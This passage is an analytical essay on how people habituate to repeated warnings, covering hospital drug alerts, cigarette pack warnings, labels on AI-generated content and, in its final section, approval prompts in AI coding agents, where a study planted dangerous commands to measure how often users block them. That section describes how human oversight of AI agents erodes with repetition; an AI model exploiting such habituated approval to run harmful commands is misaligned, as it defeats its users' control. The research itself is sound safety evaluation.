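A pilot of the depression alert in 2018 would have correctly measured a response rate of 50 to 60 percent. Even with more representative physicians, it would have missed the later decline unless it had continued until the other alerts arrived. In the accounting formula, this loss belongs in the coverage factor.

Hospitals tend to add alerts one at a time. Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* quotes a medical information officer at IU Health, an American hospital system, on how this happened there. When something went wrong, staff looked for ways to prevent it from happening again, and often added another alert. Nobody understood how all these alerts together affected the system. Each alert might prove worthwhile in its own pilot, even as the alerts become less effective collectively.

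A typical pilot also exposes each clinician to few alerts. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, 134 prescribers received 243 alerts about orders for blood thinners, and 34 percent of the alerts led to a changed order. The paper attributes this rate, which is very good for a drug alert, to careful design and a focus on clear prescribing errors. But prescribers saw fewer than two alerts each on average, so the pilot provides little evidence of how they would respond to their fiftieth alert.

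At Duke, the median doctor or other prescriber saw 12 alerts a month, while the busiest 5 percent averaged 169 and received 41 percent of all alerts. A hospital that recruits typical doctors for a pilot will therefore underestimate how many other alerts the recipient of an average alert gets at universal deployment.

### Removing alerts

If crowding weakens alerts, removing some should improve responses to the rest. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent. Doctors and other staff withdrew 5.3 percent of the orders with alerts before the change and 7.4 percent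 after it.

That increase doesn't show that people became more attentive. To see how they responded to each type of alert, the researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Drug allergy | 21.4 | 17.9 |

*Share of single alerts that staff accepted at Johns Hopkins Bayview, in percent.*

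The hospital had not changed its duplicate and allergy alerts, so they are the clearest test of whether staff attention recovered. Acceptance did not rise for either type. Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the alerts after January 2014 were all severe, and staff may always have taken those more seriously. If staff had always accepted 3.9 percent of severe alerts and 1.5 percent of intermediate ones, the overall rate before the change would have been about 2.1 percent, which matches the observed rate. This assumes that the number of severe alerts was about the same before and after the change.

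Although the acceptance rate rose, the number of withdrawn orders fell from about 3,300 to 2,900. The study did not measure how many of the lost withdrawals would have prevented harm, so it is unclear whether the fall mattered. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after irrelevant alerts were retired. That change calls for similar caution, because removing alerts that people always override lowers the override rate even if nobody's behaviour changes.

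After the change, staff at Bayview still overrode 96 percent of single interaction alerts. If they had learned that such alerts were rarely useful, a modest reduction in number would give them little reason to change their minds. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other settings showing that people respond more often to alarms that are right more often. False alarms are also a common problem with devices that monitor hospital patients' vital signs. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts from these devices found mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off.

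People may accept more false alarms when the danger is serious, as one clinician said in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a set of interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Hospitals choosing which alerts to remove therefore need to consider both how often each alert is right and how much harm it could prevent.

A Dutch trial of more selective alerts, which included 9,887 intensive care patients, had better results. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. Once a unit switched to the tailored alerts, its doctors saw only interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts* (2024) reports that patients received 12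 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the tailored alerts, with bounds of 5 to 18 percent.

This is much stronger evidence than a rise in acceptance rates, because the trial counted the drugs that patients received. Removing alerts that doctors usually ignore raises the acceptance rate even if doctors behave as before, but it does not by itself change which drugs patients receive. The trial does not show whether doctors responded better because there were fewer alerts or because the remaining ones were more often worth reading. To separate the two, some units could remove the least relevant alerts while others removed the same number at random, but few hospitals would agree to switch off useful alerts for a study.

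## Repeated surveys of smokers after new pack warnings

The law requires a warning on every cigarette pack, whereas a hospital can switch off an alert. A new warning usually reaches all packs within months. According to *Public attitudes toward larger cigarette pack warnings*, someone who smokes a pack a day could see the warning more than 7,000 times a year. The typical clinician in the New York study received a little over 4,000 reminders a year. If repetition alone could eliminate a warning's effect, it should do so with cigarette packs.

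Researchers have also surveyed smokers about these warnings for over 20 years, often going back to the same people. *Trends in Noticing and Responding to, Health Warning Labels on Cigarette Packages* (Dhungel, Borland and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 rounds of one such survey, with 49,034 smokers in Canada, England, Australia and the United States. Tobacco researchers call a fall in a warning's effect over time *wear-out*, whatever the cause. These surveys, like studies of other measures that reach a whole country at once, can seldom separate habituation from fading novelty.

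### Canada and the United States, 2002 to 2011

In 2001, Canada introduced the world's first picture warnings, which covered half of the front and back of the pack. According to the Canadian Cancer Society, 140 countries and territories required picture warnings by late 2025. American packs have carried the same small text warnings on the side since 1985.

Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in effectiveness of cigarette health warnings over time*, compared 5,309 smokers in Canada with 6,412 in the United States over eight rounds of surveys in nine years. They combined four measures of the warnings' effectiveness into an index, which fell significantly in both countries. It fell more in Canada, probably because its picture warnings were still fairly new when the surveys began, but the Canadian warnings remained more effective than the American ones throughout.

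Anyone who judged the two designs by their rate of decline would therefore have chosen the worse one, because the Canadian pictures started with a larger effect and had more to lose. Their full decline may also have been larger than the surveys measured, since the first round took place about a year after launch and missed any earlier decline.

The American decline is harder to explain by wear-out, because the text warnings were already 17 years old in 2002 and most smokers had seen them thousands of times. Something else may have lowered the scores, such as a change in who still smoked. If the same thing happened in Canada, only the part of the Canadian decline beyond the American one is due to wear-out of the pictures.

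### Attention and behaviour can move in opposite directions

How much a warning seems to have worn out also depends on what smokers are asked. *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) analyses a trial in which 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California were randomly assigned to have picture or text-only warnings on their packs for four weeks. Over that time, smokers thought less about the harms of smoking and their negative feelings faded. But their intentions to quit rose, and they more often decided against a cigarette they were about to smoke, which researchers call *forgoing* a cigarette.

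In the text-only group, too, thoughts about harm fell and intentions to quit rose, so the pictures did not cause all of these changes. Answering weekly questions about smoking may be enough to make people consider quitting. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, and smokers with picture warnings made more attempts to quit than those with text-only warnings.

Swayampakala, Thrasher and colleagues (2018), in *Over-Time Impacts of Pictorial Health Warning Labels*, found a similar split when they surveyed about 1,000 smokers each in Canada and Australia every four months for two years. In 2012 Canada enlarged its warnings to three quarters of the front and back of the pack and added leaflets with advice on quitting. Australia introduced larger pictures on plain packs. Smokers paid less attention to the warnings over time, but the warnings increasingly made them think about the risks and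 about quitting, and more of them reported forgoing cigarettes. The researchers had expected all of these responses to decline.

A smoker who already knows what a picture shows may not need to look closely to be reminded of it. The advice on quitting may also have taken time to work. However, only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who agree to repeated surveys about smoking may be unusually ready to quit.

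In South Korea, by contrast, heated tobacco users noticed warnings more often, but fewer said the warnings made them more likely to quit. The government requires updated warnings every two years for both cigarettes and heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it. *Trends in noticing and responses to cigarette and heated tobacco product warnings* (2026) reports that the share of cigarette smokers who often noticed the warnings rose from 37 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2023. Among heated tobacco users, that share rose from 26 to 50 percent, while the share who agreed that the warnings made them more likely to quit fell from 20 to 12 percent.

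Attention is therefore a poor guide to whether a warning still changes behaviour. It can overstate the loss of effect, as it may have done in Canada and Australia, or hide it, as in South Korea. The hospital alert about clinical trials lost more of its effect on referrals than on responses. The accounting formula needs a separate exposure factor for each outcome.

### Getting used to pictures in general or to one picture

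New pictures should help if smokers have got used to the old ones, but they will help less if smokers have got used to picture warnings in general. *Pictorial health warnings and wear-out effects* (2020) calls the first problem specific wear-out and the second general wear-out. It tests for both with an online experiment in ten European countries, some of which already had picture warnings while others had only text. Smokers saw a series of warnings in random order and reported their reaction to each.

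Adding a picture to the text strengthened smokers' response in every country studied. The picture made less difference in countries that already had picture warnings, even when it was new to the smokers there, which suggests that picture warnings in general wear out. New pictures also drew a stronger response than those already in use, which suggests that specific pictures wear out too.

Suppose smokers who have seen only text warnings rate a new picture 10 for effectiveness. Smokers used to picture warnings rate the same picture 8 and the pictures already on their packs 6. The familiar pictures have then lost 4 points, 2 because smokers are used to picture warnings in general and 2 because they are used to those particular pictures. Replacing the pictures would recover only the last 2 points, and these would fade again as the new pictures became familiar.

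The evidence for general wear-out is weaker because it comes from comparing countries that differ in more than their packs. A country that adopted picture warnings early may also have had higher taxes or stricter smoking bans, and the people who still smoke there may be harder to persuade. The evidence for specific wear-out avoids this problem, but it holds only if the new pictures were no more striking than the old ones. This kind of experiment also measures only the first reaction to a new picture, so it can't show how often a government should change the pictures.

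The size of warnings may matter more than rotating them. Swayampakala and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which Australia alternated two sets of seven warnings each year, while Canada used the same 16 throughout. The Canadian warnings, which covered half the front of the pack compared with 30 percent in Australia, did better on every measure for up to five years after launch. But the comparison involves only two countries, and their warnings also differed in content.

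### Two changes to British packs

By May 2017, all cigarette packs in the United Kingdom had to be *standardised*, meaning plain, without brand designs. Picture warnings covered 65 percent of the front and back. The earlier branded packs had a text warning on the front and a smaller picture on the back. In January 2021, a new set of pictures began to replace the first, in the same size and layout. For *The impact of new health warnings on standardized packaging*, Moodie, Best and Jones (2025) surveyed a group of smokers once before these changes and three times afterwards.

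| Response to the warnings | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed them often | 24.9 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 34.7 |
| Read them closely often | 8.5 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Used a case or other container to avoid them | 4.4 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Had forgone a cigarette because of them | 9.3 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Felt much more likely to quit | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

*Share of current smokers in the United Kingdom, in percent. Plain packs with larger warnings arrived between the first two surveys, and new pictures between the last two.*

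By 2019, 43 percent of the initial gain in noticing the warnings remained, as did about two thirds of the gain in forgone cigarettes. The second figure is imprecise because the initial gain was only 2.4 percentage points. Both figures also depend on the assumption that responses would have stayed at their 2016 level if the packs had not changed.

Results from Norway cast doubt on that assumption. Moodie, Best and colleagues (2021) report in *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* that Norway switched to plain packs but kept its old, smaller warnings. Between 2017 and 2018, Norwegian smokers became less likely to notice, read or think about the warnings. If British smokers would also have responded less and less to their old warnings, the new packs kept more of their effect than the comparison with 2016 suggests. The Norwegian results also show that removing the branding isn't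 enough to make smokers pay attention to an old warning again.

The British decline between 2017 and 2019 happened even though the rules required manufacturers to rotate three sets of pictures, one set a year. Smokers therefore saw new pictures and still responded less, as one would expect if much of the wear-out carried over from one set to the next.

The new set of warnings in 2021 did not produce a significant rise on any measure. The timing of the surveys makes this weaker evidence against new pictures than it seems. The 2019 survey came about two years after plain packs became compulsory, and the 2022 survey just under two years after the new warnings did. If the new pictures had raised responses for a year, the effect could have disappeared before the 2022 survey. Some messages, such as the one that smoking clogs arteries, were also unchanged.

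Responses didn't fall significantly between 2019 and 2022 either, and Moodie and colleagues suggest that the new pictures may have slowed the wear-out. But responses may have levelled off anyway, as the effect of the third brake light seems to have done after 1989. A survey in mid-2021 would have helped, since a rise followed by a fall would show that the new pictures had some effect.

### Warnings in new places

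If smokers get used to picture warnings in general, putting the warning somewhere new may be more effective than changing the picture. In 2024 Canada became the first country to require warnings on the cigarettes themselves, beginning with king-size cigarettes, which made up about 70 percent of legal sales. For *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*, Hackworth, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 999 smokers of these cigarettes a standard survey about the past month and had a separate group of 527 fill in a short diary every evening for two weeks at a time.

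Both methods showed that more people were noticing the warnings, but the standard survey gave much higher figures than the diary. In August 2024, 73 percent of people in the survey said that at least some of their cigarettes had carried a health message. On an average day that month, only 16 percent of diary entries mentioned noticing one. The survey asked directly about messages on cigarettes, whereas the diary first asked whether people had noticed any information about the harms of smoking, and then where. People also have more chances to notice a message over a month than in a single day.

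The two methods gave different results for behaviour. In the standard survey, the share of people who had stopped themselves from having a cigarette rose from 56 percent in February to 63 percent in August, and motivation to quit rose too. The diaries showed neither change. People remember a single day better than a month, which is a reason to trust the diaries more, but the diary group was smaller and better educated, and about half or more of its members dropped out between rounds. It is unclear whether the new warnings changed behaviour in their first months.

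Neither method can show wear-out yet. The share of packs carrying the new warnings was still growing between February and August as shops sold their old stock, so smokers would have noticed the warnings more often even if they were already paying less attention to each one.

In 2024 Canada also replaced the messages inside its packs, which describe the benefits of quitting and give advice on how to quit. *Changes in smokers' responses to novel efficacy messages inside cigarette packages* (Sun, Vidana-Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 4,716 smokers over eight rounds. After the change, the odds that a smoker read the messages at least sometimes were 18 percent higher, and the odds of forgoing a cigarette because of them were 14 percent higher. Attempts to quit did not rise significantly.

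A survey of this size could easily have missed a real effect on quitting. Suppose that 30 percent of smokers read the old messages, that 20 percent of those who don't read them try to quit in a given period, and that reading doubles the odds of trying. Sun and colleagues found about that difference between regular readers and those who never read the messages. An 18 percent rise in the odds of reading would then increase readership from 30 to 33.6 percent, but attempts to quit only from 24.0 to 24.5 percent. The odds of trying to quit would rise by about 3 percent, which is within the study's bounds of a 3 percent fall and a 23 percent rise. The true effect could be smaller still, because people who already want to quit may be more inclined to read advice about it.

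### Smokers who quit and policies that change together

Most of these studies analyse only people who still smoke. Smokers who take warnings seriously are more likely to try to quit, so an effective warning can remove the most responsive smokers from the sample. In a hypothetical group of 100 smokers, 40 often notice the warning. Over the next few years, 12 of those 40 quit, as do 6 of the other 60. Of the 82 who still smoke, 28 often notice the warning, so the share has fallen from 40 to 34 percent even though nobody has changed how they respond.

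Selection through quitting could account for part of the wear-out in the surveys. In the British study, the number of current smokers in the analysis fell from 6,026 in 2016 to 1,885 in 2022, and about a third of the people who answered in 2022 had quit. Moodie and colleagues found the same wear-out when they kept only people who had taken part in all four rounds. Survey dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but quitting still might, because someone can answer every round and stop smoking partway through. Researchers could check this by comparing the earlier answers of people who later quit with those of people who didn't.

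Smoking rates avoid this problem because they fall when smokers quit. *Cigarette graphic warning labels and smoking prevalence in Canada* compares Canada with the United States and estimates that picture warnings lowered the Canadian smoking rate by 2.87 to 4.68 percentage points, or 12 to 20 percent in relative terms. The US Food and Drug Administration had estimated a reduction of 0.088 points. The study shows that the agency's estimate changes greatly with the choice of years, variables and statistical model.

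The higher estimate also has a weakness, because it comes from comparing two countries and includes the effect of anything else that changed in only one of them. Tobacco in Australia's *Evidence about effects of health warnings* points out that new warnings often arrive together with tax rises, advertising campaigns or plain packs. Even if the estimate is right, it is a single figure for the years after the new warnings, so it can't show whether the effect on smoking faded as the Canadian warnings wore out.

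## Survey experiments on labels for AI-generated content

Unlike cigarette warnings, which appear on every legal pack, labels on AI-generated content appear only on posts whose origin a creator discloses or a platform detects. The share of AI content that is labeled may also change how people judge unlabeled posts, because people who see labels on some posts may draw conclusions about those without them.

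### What the labels claim and where the law requires them

Most labels describe how the content was made, usually with the words "AI-generated". Researchers call these labels *process-based*. A *harm-based* label, such as "misleading", warns that the content may deceive. A process-based label applies to an AI image that a charity uses to illustrate a true claim, but not to a genuine flood photograph that misleads people because someone presents it as a different flood.

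Since September 2025, China's broader rule has required AI-generated text, audio, images and video to carry both a visible label and a mark in the file's metadata. China also penalises removing labels and labelling human-made content as AI-generated.

The European Union's labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they require visible labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made or altered images, audio and video) and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code suggests separate icons for deepfakes, fully AI-generated content and partly altered content, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice*.

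The EU rules exempt people who post in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of social media users, so labeling depends heavily on the platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate EU law lists prominent markings among the steps very large platforms can take against serious risks, but does not make markings compulsory.

### Belief in labelled content

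In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts in Instagram's style. Six contained press photographs of real events, and six contained images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. For each person in the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened.

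Labels lowered these ratings by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The two wordings had almost the same effect, so people may have treated either label as a general warning. Wording may matter more for sharing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes earlier research in which labels that only identified a post as AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, while harm-based labels were better suited to discouraging the sharing of misinformation.

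*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 respondents in which AI labels made people less willing to believe and share political news posts, even when the claims were true. People seem to extend their reasonable doubt about an AI image to the claim that comes with it.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes et al., 2025) measured how labels affect belief in both true and false claims. Its 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts, split equally between true and false claims and between AI-generated and human-made images. Participants correctly rejected 82.1 percent of false claims with AI images when there were no labels, and 84.9 percent in the groups with labels. Mistaken belief therefore fell by 2.8 percentage points, or about 16 percent in relative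 terms. But participants in the groups with labels also believed fewer true claims with AI images. Across all posts, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

Labels on text seem to have less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the change in support in that group differed from the unlabelled group's by only 0.1 points. Given the bounds on that difference, the label is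 unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

This may be consistent with the results for images, because a picture of a politician at a protest is evidence only if it is genuine, whereas an argument for paying athletes can be just as good whoever wrote it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found both patterns in one experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Labeling a news article about a universal basic income lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

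A label that changes people's stated beliefs may not change their behaviour. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real news article and then offered them the publisher's newsletter. The article came with either its original photograph or a close AI imitation, with or without a line stating the image's source. In every group, between 36.5 and 39.3 percent signed up, and neither the image nor the label had a significant effect. A sign-up measures interest in the publisher, so the result is weak evidence about whether a label would stop someone from believing or forwarding a fake.

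### Belief in unlabelled content

Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried fact-checking warnings, people became more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. They called this the *implied truth effect*. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged headlines by 0.011, about a third as much.

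The corresponding risk with AI labels is an *implied authenticity effect*, in which seeing labels on some content makes people more likely to believe that unlabelled content is real. In the German experiment, seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations (bounds 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the direct effect. In the larger pair of experiments, partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

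In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that labeling had a total effect close to zero for political images. Their analysis suggests that people took a missing label as a sign that an image was authentic, but that seeing labels also made them more suspicious of images in general. If this is right, the total effect could move in either direction as people get used to labels, depending on which reaction fades first.

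Pawelczyk and colleagues found that trust in unlabelled images rose by 0.024 on the scale from 0 to 1 for real photographs and by 0.011 for AI images. Only the first increase was statistically significant, although the experiment was too small to show that the two differ. Greater trust in press photographs of real events is a benefit, so part of the implied authenticity effect may do good.

In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the groups that saw AI labels believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images, such as old photographs in a new context. Labelling every AI-generated image correctly would not prevent this, because a genuine photograph with a false caption would still have no AI label. One labelled group saw complete and accurate labels, while the other saw a third of the images mislabelled, but the difference between their results on these claims was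 within the range of chance. The cause may be an implied truth effect, or the labels may have directed people's attention to AI and away from older forms of deception.

### How many AI images need a label

The German results give a rough estimate of the coverage at which labels begin to reduce belief in AI images overall. Let *c* be the share of AI images with a label. Labelled images lose 0.27 standard deviations of perceived authenticity and the others gain 0.057, so:

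**average change = −0.27*c* + 0.057(1 − *c*)**

This is zero when *c* = 0.057 / (0.27 + 0.057) = 0.17. If fewer than 17 percent of AI images had labels, people would on average believe AI images more than if nobody labelled anything. The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the spillover to unlabelled images:

| Spillover used in the calculation | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for all unlabelled images | 5 |
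| Estimate for unlabelled AI images only | 11 |
| Estimate for all unlabelled images | 17 |
| Upper bound for all unlabelled images | 27 |

*Share of AI images that need a label before average belief in AI images falls, in percent.*

The estimate for AI images alone fits the question best, since the formula is about AI images, but it is also the least certain.

Actual coverage seems to be above these levels. In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. Of the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts, 58 percent had a platform label or another visible disclosure. But among deepfakes found in searches for sensitive topics such as war and elections, only 14 of 43, or 33 percent, had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20 to 50 percent. The researchers may also have missed the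 most convincing fakes, which would make actual coverage lower.

At 33 percent coverage, the formula gives an average fall of 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect at full coverage, because the spillover cancels part of the gain. On Instagram, 60 percent of labels were directly visible, while the rest appeared only in the post's description. If the same were true of the deepfakes, viewers would see a label on about 20 percent of them, and the average change would be close to zero.

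The formula has a flaw at low coverage. It gives a spillover of 0.057 even when *c* is zero, although nobody can react to labels that do not exist. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the spillover only with half of the AI images labelled. Suppose instead that it grows in proportion to coverage, reaching 0.057 at one half. The spillover is then 0.114*c*, and the average change becomes:

**−0.27*c* + 0.114*c*(1 − *c*)**

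This is below zero at every level of coverage, so labels never increase average belief in AI images. The 17 percent threshold exists only if a few labels are enough to make people trust all unlabeled content. A platform's announcement that it labels AI content might have that effect by itself. An experiment that varies coverage could settle whether a few labels have this effect.

Selection among images can also let the most harmful ones gain credibility while average belief in AI images falls, because the images that least need labels are the most likely to get them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found much higher labelling rates among posts with keywords such as "madewithai", whose creators were open about using AI. Someone who wants to deceive can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot. If only 10 percent of deceptive images carried a label, the first formula implies that belief in deceptive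 images would rise by a net 0.024 standard deviations, even if belief in AI images as a whole fell.

### What universal labelling would change

The experiments differ from ordinary use in their participants and their task. The German participants were 31 years old on average and rated their internet skills highly, and only 0.5 percent were 65 or older. They had to judge whether each event had happened, which few people do for every post they scroll past. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also told their labelled groups in advance that the platform flagged AI images. These differences probably make the direct effect of a label look larger than it would be in a real feed. The effect of age is harder to predict, because older people in the German sample were more inclined to believe the images but may also be less likely to understand the label. Any loss of effect that arises because users differ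 from the participants should be visible from the first day after launch.

The little evidence available shows no decline in the effect of labels, although any novelty effect should already be fading. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an American experiment from December 2023 in which the words "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half the effect they found in April 2025. The two experiments used different countries and images, so the difference does not show that labels became more effective.

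The experiments provide little information about habituation because each person saw so few labels; German participants saw three. In the audit, 19 percent of the Instagram posts found through searches for sensitive topics had an AI label. At that rate, someone who scrolls past 100 posts a day would see nearly 7,000 labelled posts a year, about as many warnings as a pack-a-day smoker could see, though an ordinary feed may contain fewer. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* predicts that people will learn to scroll past the labels, and the wear-out of pack warnings makes that plausible. If they do, heavy users should respond less than light users, and people who return after a long break should respond more strongly again.

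Habituation might weaken the labels' direct effect more than the spillover, because someone can stop noticing labels and still remember that the platform labels AI images. In the app store experiment, the warning that always looked the same kept 63 percent of its effect after three weeks. If AI labels also kept 63 percent of their direct effect while the spillover stayed at 0.057, the break-even coverage in the first formula would rise from 17 to 25 percent. If both effects faded at the same rate, it would stay at 17 percent.

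Growing coverage changes what people can reasonably conclude from a missing label. Assume that real photographs never carry an AI label, and let *p* be the share of all images that are AI-generated. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated is then:

***p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)**

| Share of AI images with a label | If 25 percent of images are AI-generated | If 80 percent are |
|---|---|---|
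| 0 | 25 | 80 |
| 33 | 18 | 73 |
| 58 | 12 | 63 |
| 90 | 3 | 29 |

*Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated, in percent.*

The first column of results is close to a June 2025 audit of top search results on Instagram and TikTok, which found AI content in about a quarter of posts. In such a feed, viewers are right to trust unlabelled images more as coverage improves, but that trust also makes the few unlabelled fakes more convincing. With 90 percent coverage, only 3 in 100 unlabelled images are fake, so a viewer has little reason to suspect any one of them. The spillover per unlabelled fake could therefore grow with coverage, even as the number of such fakes shrinks.

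If most images are AI-generated, a missing label is much weaker evidence that an image is authentic. Even if 90 percent of AI-generated images were labelled, 29 percent of the unlabelled images would be AI-generated. A mark on authentic photographs might then be more useful. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the earlier research on headlines found that labelling some of them "verified" removed the implied truth effect.

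The label would also become less informative as AI-generated posts become more common. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 posts are AI-generated and that 25 of those are deceptive. If every AI-generated post is labelled, one labelled post in 10 is deceptive. If 800 posts are AI-generated some years later and 50 of those are deceptive, the number of deceptive AI-generated posts has doubled, but only one labelled post in 16 is deceptive. It would be reasonable for viewers to pay less attention to the label, just as doctors pay less attention to alerts when most are irrelevant. This would be an ecological effect, caused by the mix of posts rather than by a viewer's past exposure to labels, so it should be just as strong in new users.

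Anja Bechmann of Aarhus University, who has worked on the EU's labelling code, says that using AI to create content has almost become the norm. China's rule, which covers all AI-generated content, should therefore make labels less informative sooner than the EU's rule, which covers deepfakes. The drawback of the EU's narrower rule is that viewers have to know that cartoons and other unrealistic AI images may lawfully go unlabelled.

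Before reading the article, half of the participants in Wang and colleagues' study learned that generative AI can write like a human and that news producers increasingly use it. The label reduced perceived accuracy less in this group, which hints that labels may lose their effect as AI content becomes familiar. But the gap between labeled and unlabeled articles could also have shrunk because readers became more suspicious of the unlabeled ones. A paragraph of background information is also a poor substitute for years of living with AI content.

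Labelling errors could also make labels less effective. Most participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said that users who noticed even occasional mistakes would lose trust in the labels. But people are poor at noticing such mistakes. In the newsletter experiment, 47 percent of those who saw the real, uncredited photograph thought it was AI-generated, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the unlabelled AI image. Many users could therefore lose trust in labels because they mistake real images for AI-generated ones that should have been labelled.

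### The missing long-run evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed the same people's responses to AI labels over months of ordinary use. All the experiments described here took place in a single session. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out this gap in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*. They showed 105 students images with short or detailed labels. More detail made the labels clearer without changing how believable the images seemed. However, the students had to look at each image, and the researchers warn that labels may lose effect as people get used to them.

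Outside researchers can do little about this on their own. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that they can post, reply or advertise on a live platform but can't change its underlying systems. They could attach their own warnings to some posts, for instance, but could not switch off a platform's AI labels for a random group of users. Imitation feeds give researchers full control, but participants know they are in a study.

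Platform data are also scarce. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape posts from the public sites because the access that platforms offer researchers excludes AI labels. Researchers also can't identify these four platforms' labelling decisions in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Even a complete record of labels would show only coverage, so researchers would still need to measure what people believed.

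China's rule has applied for more than a year, long enough for habituation to appear in repeated surveys. But because the rule started everywhere on the same date, it is hard to separate habituation from other changes, as with the third brake light. For example, AI images have become more realistic, so people might believe more of them in 2027 than in 2025 even if the labels worked just as well.

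## Approval prompts and uncertainty warnings in AI assistants

AI coding agents write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Before running a command that could do damage, many show an approval prompt asking the user to allow or deny it. The prompt prevents harm only if users deny dangerous commands. Because the software records every answer, there is more evidence about repeated exposure to these prompts than about repeated exposure to labels on AI-generated content.

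### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so these high rates may not mean that people click without reading.

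Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and that two users each deny 3 percent of the safe ones. The first user also denies every dangerous request, and so approves 96.9 percent of all requests. The second approves every dangerous request, and so approves 97.0 percent. An approval rate therefore can't show whether users are blocking dangerous requests, just as a hospital's override rate can't show whether its doctors are ignoring useful alerts.

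Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a request that clearly deserves denial, so that anyone who approves it has made a mistake. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) blocked it, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

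### The decline during a session

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Taking the blocking rate as the prompt's effect would give an exposure factor of about 0.3, compared with 0.63 for the unchanging warning in the app store experiment. But forbidden requests were common in the app store experiment, whereas these testers had seen only ordinary prompts before the planted one, so they had better reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

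Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group. Even if only 100 of them saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts, a measured rate of 5 percent would suggest a true rate between about 2 and 11 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline. Anthropic also tested the same commands with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of them regardless of session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

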